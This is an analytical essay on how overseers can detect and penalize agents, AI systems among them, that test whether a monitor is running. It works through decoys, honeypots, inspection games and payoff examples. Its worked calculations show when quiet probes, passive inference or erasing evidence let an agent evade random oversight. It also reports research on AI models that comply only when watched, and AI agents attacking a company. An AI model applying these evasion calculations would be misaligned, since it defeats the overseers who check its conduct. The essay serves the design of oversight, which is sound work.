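# Penalizing agents that test whether they are monitored: decoys, detected probes and deterrence

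## Why an agent would test for a monitor, and how a decoy exposes the test

A hidden monitor works when an agent cannot tell whether it is being watched, because the agent then has to behave all the time. An agent that can tell needs to behave only while the monitor runs, so an agent with something to hide gains by finding out whether it is running. Overseers can expose the attempt with a decoy, which is a fake file, password or server that raises an alarm when someone touches it. Security engineers built decoys to catch thieves and spies, but a decoy can also catch an agent that is only checking whether anyone is watching. The overseer can then penalize the check itself.

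### A credential nobody needs

Suppose an agent has access to a company's shared files. The agent could be an employee, an intruder using an employee's account, or an AI program doing office work. It wants to copy customer records that it has no legitimate reason to copy, and it does not know whether the company logs which files it opens. In a folder of old scripts, it finds a text file with a username and password for the payroll database. No job at the company requires that password.

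A *monitor* is any process that records or reviews what the agent does and can lead to a penalty. A *probe* is an action the agent takes to learn whether a monitor or a decoy is present, such as looking through the running programs for logging software, or trying the password on something harmless to see whether anyone reacts. The agent can also judge from what it sees anyway, such as a colleague being reprimanded the morning after he opened a certain folder. This is *passive inference*, and it gives the overseer nothing extra to detect because the agent takes no extra action.

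An agent may passively infer that it is being observed if, for example, overseers feed a monitor's findings back to it. To reduce this risk, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, proposes a one-way channel. The monitor collects records of actions and network activity, but it never queries the agent, changes its inputs or rewards, or writes findings to storage that the agent can reach. The agent may still work out that it is being observed, so the controls have to hold up in that case too.

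The payroll password may be a *decoy*, a planted object with no legitimate use. If it sends an alert when somebody opens or uses it, it is a *canary token*. Krebs on Security (2023) describes a popular version that looks like the key to a company's cloud account but opens nothing and alerts its owner when somebody tries to use it. If the password leads to a fake payroll server that admits visitors and records what they do, the server is a *honeypot*. Any recorded contact with a decoy is a *touch*. Copying the customer records, which is the company's main concern, is the *violation*.

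Intruders test for monitors. MITRE ATT&CK's *Software Discovery* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, last revised in May 2026, lists more than a hundred groups, campaigns and programs that look for security software on the machines they enter. They often change their behavior based on what they find. A malicious program called Epic shuts itself down if it finds anti-malware services running. The hacking group Turla has collected security logs that may show whether defenders had noticed its malware. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Log Enumeration* (2023), intruders may also read logs in real time to follow the defenders' response and adjust to it. The catalogue is a collection of cases, so it cannot show what share of intruders test for monitors. Preventive controls cannot easily stop these checks because they use ordinary system functions, so overseers turn to detection.

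### From planting to response

The overseer first has to put the decoy where the agent will meet it, which can be hard. Outflank's *Catching red teams with honeypots part 1* reports that several clients who had hired the firm to break into their systems said afterwards that they had planted decoys. The firm's testers had either never come across them or not found them interesting. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, describes two exploratory runs in which a small language model acting as an attacker found a genuine leaked key, exported the protected records within six requests, and never requested a decoy. The model had no need to request one because it already had what it needed, though two runs show only that this can happen.

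The object must also be one that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. Lance Spitzner, in an article for Symantec (2003), gives the example of a hospital that adds a fake medical record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. An employee who opens a real record may be treating the patient, but the fake record has no patient to treat. Backup programs open every file they find, so the overseer has to exempt them.

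Contact with a decoy then has to trigger an alert, preferably from somewhere the agent cannot reach. *Honeyfiles* (Yuill, Zappe and colleagues, 2004) put the alarm on the central file server. An intruder who fully controlled a workstation might find or disable an alarm on that machine, but would still have to request the file from the server. When someone opened a marked file, the server logged the event and emailed the file's owner the file's name and the address of the computer that had opened it.

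Attribution starts with that address. Spitzner suggests the neater method of planting a different fake login in each executive's mailbox, so that if someone later tries one, investigators can tell whose mail that person has been reading. A network address doesn't always identify a single client, and Ghifiardi notes that blocking a shared address can also cut off innocent clients.

Finally, the defender must choose how to respond when a decoy is used. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) lists the options for a login with a decoy password: notify an administrator, trace the source, shut the account, let the login proceed on a honeypot, or let it proceed as usual under a silent alarm. The choice matters more than usual when the agent is testing for a monitor, since a visible response reveals the monitor. The response can also be very fast. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, the system refused an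 attacker's otherwise valid access token 303 milliseconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy service, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

### Catching violations, catching probes, and sowing doubt

The most familiar use of a decoy is to catch a violation. For example, an agent that wants payroll data uses a decoy payroll password, which triggers an alert during the theft. Ghifiardi measured catching violations separately from preventing them. A small language model had to export records from a mock service, with 20 trials under each of three conditions. It succeeded in all 20 trials when a debugging page leaked the real key, and in none when the page was removed or offered a canary token instead of the key. With the canary token, the system also identified and cut off the model in 19 of the 20 trials. Removing the leaked key accounted for all the measurable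 prevention, and the decoy added the knowledge of who had tried. The experiment covered only one mock service and one weak model whose instructions named the pages to visit. However, few studies compare a decoy with the same defense minus the decoy, and without that comparison, people can credit the decoy with effects produced by the rest of the defense.

A decoy can also catch an agent that is only probing and has not yet taken anything. The agent opens a suspicious file to see what is inside, and opening it sets off the alarm. Yuill and colleagues note that an intruder usually has to open a honeyfile to find out what it contains. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* reports a similar case, in which an intruder stole secrets from the software company's code repositories and ran a scanning program to check which of the stolen keys worked. The check set off a planted key. The intruder was testing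 whether the keys were live, which is not quite the same as testing whether anyone was watching. However, the report adds that the same scanner recognizes some freely available canary tokens without making the call that triggers the alert.

A token from Thinkst (2022), a company that makes such tools, uses no bait. It raises an alert whenever anyone runs a chosen command on a machine, while the command still returns its normal output. The company's examples are commands that intruders run to learn about the system they have entered. An overseer could also choose a command that lists security software, so that the probe alone would raise the alert.

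A decoy can make agents unsure which objects are real even if no agent touches it. An agent that knows the company uses decoys may leave the payroll password alone, and may hesitate over genuine files too. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes the key idea of deception as manipulating an attacker's beliefs so that the attacker decides badly. It also sorts techniques by whether they aim to protect assets or to detect attacks. These goals can conflict. Thinkst's *Canarytokens* (2020) relies on attackers who seldom stop to ask whether an object is a trap, which is a reason to keep quiet about decoys, but agents will have these doubts only if they have heard that decoys are in use.

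### Bait for thieves and bait for agents looking for oversight

Designers usually put decoys where an intruder expects to find something valuable. Zeltser's guide to planting them suggests links to a fake "admin dashboard" in a project's documentation or in the instruction files of AI agents. A decoy meant to expose probing would go where someone might look for signs of oversight. In the company's folder, it might be a file that appears to hold the logging settings. Such a file would interest someone trying to learn what the company logs, but would be of little use to someone who only wants customer records.

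Outflank, for example, recommends an alert on any unexpected read of a Windows monitoring tool's configuration file. Yuill and colleagues name log files as possible bait because they hold evidence of the attack, and MITRE ATT&CK advises defenders to watch for unusual users reading logs. Many of these are working files with an alarm attached, not decoys in the strict sense. Legitimate programs read them too, so false alarms are more likely unless the overseer first learns what normal reading looks like.

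Most of the published evidence concerns decoys that look valuable. Ghifiardi's bait was a service key, and the intruders in Grafana's repositories were looking for cloud credentials. A thief may touch such a decoy, or an agent may touch it to test whether it is a trap, and the alert looks the same in both cases. High touch rates for fake passwords are therefore weak evidence that a fake logging file would catch agents looking for monitors.

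### Honeyfiles, honeytokens and honeywords

Defenders planted decoy files before the word "honeytoken" existed. In the 1980s Cliff Stoll was tracking German hackers through the computers of the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, and he wrote bait files to keep them connected long enough to trace the line. The survey *Deception Techniques In Computer Security* reports that in 1994 the system Tripwire used an integrity checker on planted files to detect intruders. Augusto Paes de Barros coined "honeytoken" on a mailing list in 2003, and Spitzner's article that July used it for any honeypot that is not a computer. Spitzner expected honeytokens to serve mainly against insiders, who know the real systems and have access to them. He also warned that a confused employee may touch one, so other evidence has to establish intent.

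Yuill and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic system the following year and let any user of a file server mark any file as bait, or a "honeyfile". They tested it on three students with security skills, each of whom opened at least one honeyfile. The students found the files dull and did not search them diligently. Yuill and colleagues also compare honeyfiles to landmines, arguing that hackers who know about them may stay away, or slow down and grow cautious. The test counted detections, so it provides no evidence for or against this deterrent effect.

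Juels and Rivest quantified this doubt for a thief who steals passwords. Websites store scrambled versions of passwords, and a thief who steals the file can often unscramble many of them. Under the honeywords scheme, the site stores a list of *k* passwords for each user, one real and the rest fake, with a recommended *k* of 20. A separate hardened server stores only the position of the real one. The thief can either do nothing or try one password from the list, which gets him in if it is real and sets off an alarm if it is fake.

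Juels and Rivest call a way of generating fake passwords *ε-flat* if the best possible thief who tries one of the passwords picks the real one with probability *ε*. Any thief who tries one is then caught with probability at least 1 − *ε*. If the fakes are indistinguishable from the real password, *ε* is 1/*k*, where *k* is the total number of passwords. With 20 passwords, the thief has a 5 percent chance of success and a 95 percent chance of setting off an alarm. Juels and Rivest suggest, without testing it, that even a 25 percent chance of detection might deter an attack altogether. The scheme works because the thief has no safe way to check a candidate. If he also steals the list of the real passwords' positions from the second server, he can tell which password is real.

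For this reason, some later work tries to make decoys harder to tell from real objects. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) builds fake credentials around a company's own names and conventions and reports that "human acceptance" rises from 6.2 to 100 percent. Both figures come from a formula, and no people judged the credentials, so it is still unknown whether the better fakes would fool a person.

### Two predictions

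Suppose the company now penalizes every probe it detects. One prediction is that this restores deterrence. The agent cannot check the payroll password or the logging file without risking an alert, so it stays uncertain whether it is monitored, and if the penalty is large enough, it leaves the customer records alone.

The rival prediction is *substitution*, in which penalties shift agents toward quieter ways of finding out whether they are monitored. Agents that probe openly lose their access or learn to stop, and those that remain rely on passive inference or on inspection that triggers nothing. This prediction already has some support. Yuill and colleagues concede that an intruder who first learns which files the owner really uses, and opens only those, will avoid the bait. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the AI models behind attacks, cites work in which attacking agents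 skip machines they suspect are honeypots.

A fall in touches fits both predictions, so the company cannot decide between them by counting alerts. It needs a count of violations that does not depend on the decoys, such as a later audit of which customer records left the company. If violations fall along with touches, and fall as far in unmonitored folders as in monitored ones, that favors restored deterrence. If touches fall while violations hold steady or move to unmonitored folders, the agents still know where the monitor is, which favors substitution. An experimenter can also measure this knowledge directly by having agents judge, before and after the penalties begin, which folders are monitored. If their accuracy drops toward chance and violations drop too, that would favor restored deterrence. If their accuracy stays high while touches disappear, that would mean the agents have found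 a source of information that triggers fewer alerts.

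## When a hidden monitor deters an agent that can test for it

A small example shows when a hidden monitor deters an agent, how a test defeats the monitor, and how much deterrence a penalty for testing can restore. Suppose the company monitors its customer records on 40 percent of days, chosen at random, and the agent does not know which. The agent gains 10 if it copies the records on an unmonitored day and loses 40 if it copies them on a monitored day. It gets 0 if it leaves them alone. Only the relative sizes of these payoffs matter.

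An agent that acts without checking for the monitor has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10. It does better to leave the records alone, so running the monitor on 40 percent of days is enough to deter it. The company could monitor even less, because acting without checking breaks even when the monitor runs on 20 percent of days, and any higher share deters this agent.

### The inspection game

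So far only the agent has made a choice. In an *inspection game*, the subject of a 2002 handbook chapter by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, the inspector chooses too. Here the inspector is the company, which decides each day whether to monitor while the agent decides whether to violate, and neither sees the other's decision first. The company would stop paying for monitoring if the agent always complied, but the agent would violate if it were never monitored. In equilibrium both therefore choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing.

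Suppose a day of monitoring costs the company 2 and saves it 20 if the agent attempts a violation that day. The agent then violates on 10 percent of days, because at that rate monitoring saves 0.1 × 20 = 2 a day on average, which equals its cost. The company monitors on 20 percent of days, the rate at which the agent breaks even by violating without testing for the monitor. If the agent's loss rises from 40 to 90, the company can cut monitoring to 10 percent of days, but the agent still violates on 10 percent, since that rate depends only on the company's costs and savings. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models one AI system solving tasks while another audits it, and there too a heavier penalty makes audits less frequent without changing compliance. Game theorists call this the "paradox of penalties".

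The paradox goes away if the company can commit to a monitoring rate and the agent learns of it before choosing. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies such commitments. One example is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and applicants then decide whether to lie. Lying is worth the payment minus the chance of an audit times the penalty. The company's example has the same form if the forfeited gain of 10 and the further loss of 40 are combined into a penalty of 50, since 10 − 0.4 × 50 is also −10. The paper proves that a heavier penalty can only help an agency that commits to its audit rates in advance.

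The 40 percent rate in the example is such a commitment, and it is hard to keep. Once the agent believes it and leaves the records alone, the monitor catches nobody, and the company may be tempted to switch it off. If checking the true rate takes the agent even a little effort, an agent that believes the promise won't check, and a company that knows this has no reason to keep its word. An agent that can follow this reasoning will not believe the promise. According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, the overseer can restore commitment by handing the monitoring to a supervisor with separate rewards for doing it, though the supervisor may then collude with the agent.

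### Learning the odds and learning the draw

An agent that learns how often the monitor runs does the company no harm. If it confirms that the monitor runs on 40 percent of days, it has confirmed that it's a bad bet to act without knowing whether the monitor is on. The company has a problem when the agent learns whether the monitor is running today.

Both kinds of learning can come from the same surveillance. In *security games*, a family of models related to inspection games, a defender spreads patrols or inspections over several targets to deter attackers. An attacker who watches an airport for a month may learn that a patrol visits a certain gate on 40 percent of nights. An attacker with an accomplice at the gate can learn whether the patrol is there tonight. Knowing how often the patrol comes may well persuade the attacker to stay away, but an accomplice makes the attack safe by reporting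 when the patrol is absent.

If the company's agent has a free and perfect probe for whether the monitor is on that day, it copies the records on the 60 percent of days when the monitor is off and behaves on the rest. Its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = +6, so deterrence fails. Raising the penalty for violating from 40 to 400 would not change this payoff, because the agent never incurs the penalty. More monitoring lowers the payoff only in proportion to the unmonitored days it removes. With the monitor on for 90 percent of days, the agent still expects +1.

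The company's logs would contain no violations, since every violation falls on a day without monitoring. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a paper on AI models that behave well only under observation, defines a measure of this pattern called the *oversight flip*, which is a model's compliance rate under monitoring minus its compliance rate without monitoring. The agent with the perfect probe scores 1, the highest possible value. An agent that acts without knowing whether it is monitored scores 0, but so does an honest agent, so the measure is informative only alongside the compliance rates themselves.

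The agent would give up as much as 6 of its payoff to use the probe, because without it the agent would leave the records alone and get 0. A probe is worth most when the company monitors just often enough to deter the agent, so an overseer that keeps monitoring to that minimum gives the agent the strongest reason to test for it. At that minimum, a monitoring rate of 20 percent, a perfect probe is worth 8. It is worth 4 at a rate of 10 percent, because the agent would profit from acting even without a probe, and 1 at a rate of 90 percent.

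If probing barely reduces the agent's payoff, the company also has to monitor much more often to deter it. Suppose a look reduces the payoff by 1. If the company monitored on 20 percent of days, the agent would always look first and expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = +7. The company can bring that down to zero only by monitoring on 90 percent of days. If a look reduces the payoff by 8 or more, the agent gains nothing by looking, and monitoring on 20 percent of days is enough again. A penalty for probing is one way to make the reduction larger.

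### Keeping the draw secret

Random oversight deters an agent that maximizes its own payoff only if the agent cannot learn the draw before it acts. This is how Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, summarize the result of Joshua Gans and Richard Holden's *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026). In the model, as Market Business News describes it in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, a provider sets an AI agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work. The agent can take an authorized or an unauthorized path, and if it takes the unauthorized one, it can spend effort on hiding that it did.

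Infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in this model if the draw stays secret, evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, and the provider can write strong enough penalties into the agent's objective. The free probe in the company's example breaks the secrecy condition. Erasing evidence also weakens deterrence, even without a probe. If the agent can wipe the record of a violation half the time, monitoring on 40 percent of days deters no better than monitoring on 20 percent would, and an agent that violates without probing breaks even on average. If it can always wipe the record with little effort, no penalty will deter it.

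Gans and Holden also find that more auditing makes some agents stop violating and makes the rest hide their violations more thoroughly. The example can show why. An agent that values the records at 100 instead of 10 still profits from acting blind at monitoring rates of both 40 and 60 percent. A trick that lowers its chance of leaving evidence on a monitored day by ten percentage points is worth 5.6 to this agent at the lower rate and 8.4 at the higher one. As Market Business News points out, a falling detection rate among the remaining violators would not show that the problem had gone away. These are predictions from a model, and Gans and Holden did not test them on a working system.

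The company could satisfy the secrecy condition by logging all access to the customer records and drawing the days to review only afterwards. Zhu and colleagues note that this kind of review cannot reveal its draw before the agent acts, because the overseer labels the action only after it is complete. However, the review comes too late to stop the copying.

If the monitor has to be running during the violation to catch it, the company can still make the agent's probe result out of date. Suppose that between the probe and the violation, with probability *r*, the company randomly decides again whether to run the monitor. An agent that has just found the monitor off now faces monitoring with probability 0.4*r*, and its overall payoff falls from 6 to 6 − 12*r*. At *r* = 0.5 the payoff reaches zero, so even a perfect probe is worthless to the agent, although the company uses no decoys and no penalties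 for probing.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* goes further and considers an overseer who cannot punish at all. The overseer gives an AI system a mixture of real tasks and tests without revealing which is which. A misaligned system, meaning one whose aims conflict with the overseer's, may then reveal itself in a test, or behave well in a real task because it could be a test. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), the overseer can achieve either effect as fully as it likes with enough tests. The abstract also claims that tests still expose misaligned systems when the AI has partial information about which tasks are real, but it does not claim that they still induce good behavior, which deterrence requires.

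### Loud probes and quiet probes

An overseer often cannot keep the draw secret, but it can try to penalize probing. Suppose the company plants decoys that catch a perfect probe with probability *c*. A caught probe lowers the agent's payoff by 40, but the agent can still copy the records if it finds the monitor off. Its expected payoff from probing is now 6 − 40*c*, which is negative once *c* exceeds 0.15, so the decoys can miss more than four probes in five and still restore deterrence.

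If the company also locks out every agent it catches probing, the threshold drops to about 0.13. The lockout adds little here because the penalty already provides most of the deterrence. Without the penalty, a lockout would deter this agent only if the decoys caught every probe, because an agent locked out before it copies anything is no worse off than one that never tried.

If the decoys catch 20 percent of these probes, the agent expects 6 − 8 = −2 and stops using them. But it may have a quieter probe that is right 90 percent of the time, whether the monitor is on or off, and that the decoys catch only 5 percent of the time. The agent violates whenever this probe indicates that the monitor is off. Correct answers on unmonitored days add 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 to its expected payoff, and wrong answers on monitored days subtract 0.4 × 0.1 × 40 = 1.6, leaving 3.8. After subtracting an expected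 penalty of 0.05 × 40 = 2 for probing a decoy, the agent still expects +1.8, so it switches to the quiet probe.

A company that counted alerts would see the switch as a success. If the agent looks once a day, the share of days with an alert falls from 20 percent to 5 percent, but the share with a violation falls only from 60 percent to 58 percent. The rival prediction describes this substitution, which requires only that the agent choose the better of two payoffs.

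The company can respond by doubling the penalty for probing to 80. The quiet probe then yields 3.8 − 4 = −0.2, so the agent gives it up as well. Any penalty above 76 would deter it, but 80 leaves little room for error. If the decoys catch 4 percent of quiet probes instead of 5, the probe yields +0.6 and the agent gains by using it. The company would struggle to tell these two rates apart because it knows only about the probes it catches. Deterring an equally accurate probe that the decoys catch 1 percent of the time would take a penalty above 380, and an innocent employee who stumbled on a decoy might receive it too.

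### Alarms that stop when the monitor stops

All of these figures are for decoys that can catch a probe on any day. Some overseers may instead rely on the main monitor to detect probing, for instance by having it flag any agent that searches for logging software. In that case, nobody can catch a probe while the monitor is off, so the expected penalty falls to 40% of its former size.

If only the running monitor can catch the loud probe, it must do so more than 37.5 percent of the time to deter the agent, compared with 15 percent for decoys that always run. The expected penalty for the quiet probe falls from 2 to 0.8, which leaves the agent with an expected gain of +3.0. Doubling the penalty to 80 no longer deters the agent, because it still expects to gain +2.2. Deterring it would take a penalty of more than 190.

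If the alarm for probing works only when the monitor is on, the agent can also infer from any reprimand for probing that the monitor is on. Decoys that always run prevent this inference, because they produce the same alert on monitored and unmonitored days. They are in effect a second, much narrower monitor, which the company can leave on because people seldom have a reason to touch a decoy. How often the decoys catch a probe depends on how the company deploys them, including what share of its machines are decoys.

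### Inference without a probe

The agent can also rely on passive inference, which sets off no decoys. Let *q* be the accuracy of this inference, again the same on monitored and unmonitored days. The agent's payoff is 0.6 × 10 × *q* − 0.4 × 40 × (1 − *q*) = 22*q* − 16, which is positive when *q* is above about 0.73. The formula does not include the penalty for probing, so raising that penalty has no effect on this agent.

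| How the agent decides | Payoff if a caught probe costs 40 | Payoff if a caught probe costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts blind | −10 | −10 |
| Loud probe, always right, caught 20% of the time | −2 | −10 |
| Quiet probe, 90% right, caught 5% of the time | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Passive inference, 70% right | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Passive inference, 80% right | +1.6 | +1.6 |

An agent whose passive inference is 80 percent accurate would slightly prefer the quiet probe under the lower penalty. Under the higher penalty, it would drop the probe and keep violating, losing very little, and the company would receive no alerts from it.

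The agent starts with a 40 percent belief that it is monitored and benefits from violating only if that falls below 20 percent. An observation must therefore be at least 2.67 times as likely on an unmonitored day as on a monitored one before the agent should act on it, which gives the accuracy threshold of 0.73. Weaker clues can reach this threshold in combination. If the agent has two independent clues, each 65 percent accurate, acting on either alone has an expected value of −1.7, but violating only when both suggest that the monitor is off has an expected value of about +0.6. Removing the most obvious clue may therefore not be enough to deter the agent if several weaker ones remain.

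The company has other ways to deter an agent that relies on imperfect inference. Doubling the loss for the violation itself, from 40 to 80, raises the accuracy the agent needs from 0.73 to about 0.84, because each mistake now brings a larger loss. Monitoring on 60 percent of days instead of 40 percent raises it to about 0.86. Gans and Holden discuss giving an agent credit for stopping or for disclosing a problem, and in the example a credit of 3 on every day without a violation raises the accuracy needed to about 0.80. The heavier loss does not deter an agent that always knows whether the monitor is on. That agent stops only if the monitor never switches off, or if the violation is worth no more than the credit for refraining.

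### A calculating agent, known odds and a penalty that hurts

The arithmetic describes an agent that compares expected payoffs and chooses the option with the highest. A real agent might ignore a difference as small as the one between +1.8 and −0.2, or might never work it out. Its behavior might also come from training. *Training Natural Schemers* describes an experiment that rewards an AI model for following a company policy that works against users. A model whose goal is to help users can earn the same reward by following the policy only when it is observed. If training produces that habit, the model may behave differently when monitored even if it calculates no payoffs, and announcing a new penalty for probing may not change what it does.

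The agent in the example also knows that the monitor runs on 40 percent of days. Real agents have to estimate the rate, often by watching what happens to others. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that the company monitors as announced and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that no monitor exists. It then sees five violations by colleagues go unpunished. If the monitor would have caught any violation on a monitored day, the agent should now put the chance of monitoring on a given day at about 16 percent. That is below the 20 percent needed to deter it, so it acts without testing for the monitor.

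*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) raises this problem when discussing a July 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents believed that somebody would scrutinize their transcripts, but they watched one another attack for days without consequence. The paper's model leaves out learning, but the paper notes that agents with this experience would lower their estimate of the chance of detection, and that deterrence erodes unless detection is sometimes real and visible. That conflicts with keeping the draw secret, since each visible punishment may also show agents where the monitor was running. Putting the target out of the agents' reach avoids the conflict, because in the model it works whatever they believe about detection.

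Finally, a penalty deters an agent only if the agent tries to avoid it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary who perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes course to avoid punishment, and that a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to respond in this way. While a provider still controls an AI agent, it can write the penalty into the agent's objective, as Gans and Holden assume. Even then, the penalty may not deter the agent. Gans and Holden consider an agent that has an impossible task and earns credit only for completing it. If the harshest penalty is losing that credit, the agent risks nothing by making an unauthorized attempt, because it would also earn nothing by stopping.

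## Game models of decoys that an intruder can test

An agent inside a company may want to know whether a monitor is running. Similarly, an intruder exploring a network may want to know whether each machine it finds is a decoy, or honeypot. Game theorists have modeled the intruder's problem in detail, and some of their models let the intruder test a machine before attacking it. An overseer can respond to such testing by adding decoys or by penalizing the test, and a small example compares the two.

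### How many decoys offset a probe

Suppose a network holds real machines and honeypots that look alike. An intruder gains 10 by attacking a real machine, loses 20 by attacking a honeypot, and gets 0 if it leaves. It knows that a share *d* of the machines are honeypots. If it attacks a machine at random, its expected payoff is 10(1 − *d*) − 20*d* = 10 − 30*d*. The payoff is zero when one third of the machines are honeypots, and any larger share deters the intruder.

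If the intruder has a probe that is right 80 percent of the time about both kinds of machine, and attacks only machines that look real, its expected payoff per machine probed is 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *d*) − 0.2 × 20 × *d* = 8 − 12*d*. This reaches zero only when two thirds of the machines are honeypots, so the defender now needs four honeypots for every two real machines, up from one.

A penalty for probing can also help deter the intruder. When half the machines are honeypots, an intruder that can't probe stays away, but one that can probe expects to gain 2, so an expected penalty of 2 per probe deters it. If every honeypot reports probes and no real machine does, half of all probes lead to a penalty, so each penalty has to be 4. The intruder may also keep probing new machines until one looks real. The eventual attack is then worth 4 on average, but finding a target takes two probes on average,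 so an expected penalty of 2 per probe is still enough.

| Share of honeypots | Payoff from attacking blind | Payoff from probing first | Expected penalty per probe that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4 | +5.6 | No penalty is enough |
| One third | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| 50% | −5 | +2 | 2 |
| 60% | −8 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two thirds | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Decoys and penalties for probing are therefore partial substitutes. When the share of honeypots is between one third and two thirds, adding ten percentage points lets the defender cut the expected penalty for probing by 1.2. Below one third, the intruder profits from attacking even without a probe, so a heavy penalty for probing at 20 percent honeypots, for example, would only lead it to skip the probe and attack.

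### The honeypot selection game

In a real network, a database server full of customer records attracts more interest than an office desktop, so the defender also has to decide what each honeypot should imitate. Píbil, Lisý and colleagues (2012), in *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks*, study this choice in the *honeypot selection game*.

Each real server is first given a random importance value. The defender sees these values, adds a fixed number of honeypots, and chooses the value that each honeypot appears to have. The attacker then sees the combined list, in no meaningful order, and attacks one machine. The attacker gains the machine's value if it is real and nothing if it is a honeypot, and the defender loses the same amount. The attacker knows how many honeypots there are and how likely each combination of real server values is, but not which machines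 are honeypots.

The most tempting honeypot is not always the best one. If the real servers are worth 4 and 3, a honeypot that appears to be worth 5 will catch an attacker that goes for the highest value, but a warier attacker may distrust it and choose the server worth 4.

The smallest version of the game is easy to solve by hand. The network has one real server, worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and one honeypot. Without the honeypot, the attacker would expect to gain 1.5. Suppose the honeypot always imitates a server worth 2. An attacker that sees a 1 and a 2 knows that the 1 is real and takes it. If it sees two 2s, it has an even chance of gaining 2. Its expected gain is therefore 1 in either case. If the honeypot instead copies the value of the real server, the attacker always has to guess, and its expected gain falls to 0.75. No other honeypot strategy makes it lower.

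Larger versions need a computer, but they reduce to a *linear program*, an optimization problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The main unknowns are the probabilities that the defender adds each possible set of honeypots. For any list the attacker might see, the attacker's payoff from attacking a particular machine is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The attacker will choose the machine with the largest payoff, but a maximum is not a weighted sum. The program therefore adds one variable for each list and requires it to be at least as large as the payoff from every possible attack. Minimizing the total of these variables lowers each one to the attacker's best payoff.

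This works because the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so lowering the attacker's payoff raises the defender's. The program grows exponentially with the number of machines, which limits it to small networks.

Píbil and colleagues solved the game for five real servers, valued from 1 to 4, and up to five honeypots. A defender that always imitates the most valuable servers gains almost nothing from honeypots after the first. Under the optimal strategy, the defender spreads honeypots over several values and seldom imitates the least valuable servers, and the attacker's payoff keeps falling as the number of honeypots grows.

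### Probes that can give the wrong answer

In some earlier honeypot models, the defender chooses the answer to each probe. A rational defender then answers at random, and the attacker ignores the answers. Píbil and colleagues instead make the answer depend on whether the machine is a real server or a honeypot. In their numerical tests, a probe recognizes a real server 90 percent of the time and a honeypot 70 percent of the time. The attacker has three probes and sees each answer before choosing the next probe.

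If a machine is equally likely to be real or a honeypot, one "real" answer raises the probability that it is real to 75 percent, and three raise it to 96 percent. This calculation favors the attacker because it treats repeated answers from one machine as independent, although a honeypot that fools a test once will often fool the same test again. Independent answers would make a large difference in the first example, where an intruder that probed each machine twice and attacked only after two "real" answers would profit as long as fewer than eight ninths of the machines were honeypots.

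Even when the attacker can probe servers, the attacker's expected payoff falls almost linearly as the defender adds up to five honeypots. The defender also imitates the most valuable servers more often than in the game without probes. Píbil and colleagues suggest that this is because probing gives the attacker a better chance of telling real servers from honeypots, which puts the most valuable servers at greater risk. *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* (Kiekintveld, Lisý and Píbil, 2015) presents both games and a third that uses attack graphs, which represent the possible steps of an attack.

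The honeypot selection game cannot show whether honeypots deter anyone. The attacker's payoff for attacking a honeypot is 0, so it loses nothing by attacking, and the outcome depends only on how often it attacks a honeypot instead of a real server. Probing doesn't reduce its payoff either. The limit of three probes represents the time an attacker has before somebody notices it, but the limit is the same whether it probes honeypots or real servers.

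### Disguises that leak evidence

An attacker may also detect a honeypot without deliberately testing it. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) models this as a *signaling game*, in which an informed player sends a message and another player acts on it. The defender knows which machines are honeypots and presents each machine as real or as a honeypot, truthfully or not. The attacker sees only how the defender presents a machine, and then attacks or withdraws.

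If the attacker has no way to check the defender's message, it learns nothing from it. The defender has no reason to be truthful, because always telling the truth would direct the attacker to the real machines. The attacker therefore decides based only on the share of honeypots, and attacks either every machine or none. With Pawlick and Zhu's payoffs, it stops attacking when the share rises from 40 to 41 percent, and the defender's payoff jumps.

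Pawlick and Zhu then add a detector to make a *signaling game with evidence*. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018), the detector raises an alarm with probability *β* when the defender misrepresents a machine and with probability *α* when the defender presents it truthfully. A perfect detector has *β* = 1 and *α* = 0, and a detector with *β* = *α* is useless. The attacker uses the alarm, or its absence, to revise its estimate of whether the machine is a honeypot.

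Suppose the defender in the first example presents every machine as real, and the intruder has a detector with *β* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.2. The intruder attacks even after an alarm if fewer than one ninth of the machines are honeypots, and withdraws even without an alarm if more than two thirds are. Between these shares, it attacks only when there is no alarm. If *β* rises to 0.9 and *α* falls to 0.1, the two thresholds move to about 5 percent and about 82 percent. With a better detector, then, the defender needs a larger share of honeypots to deter the intruder whether or not there is an alarm.

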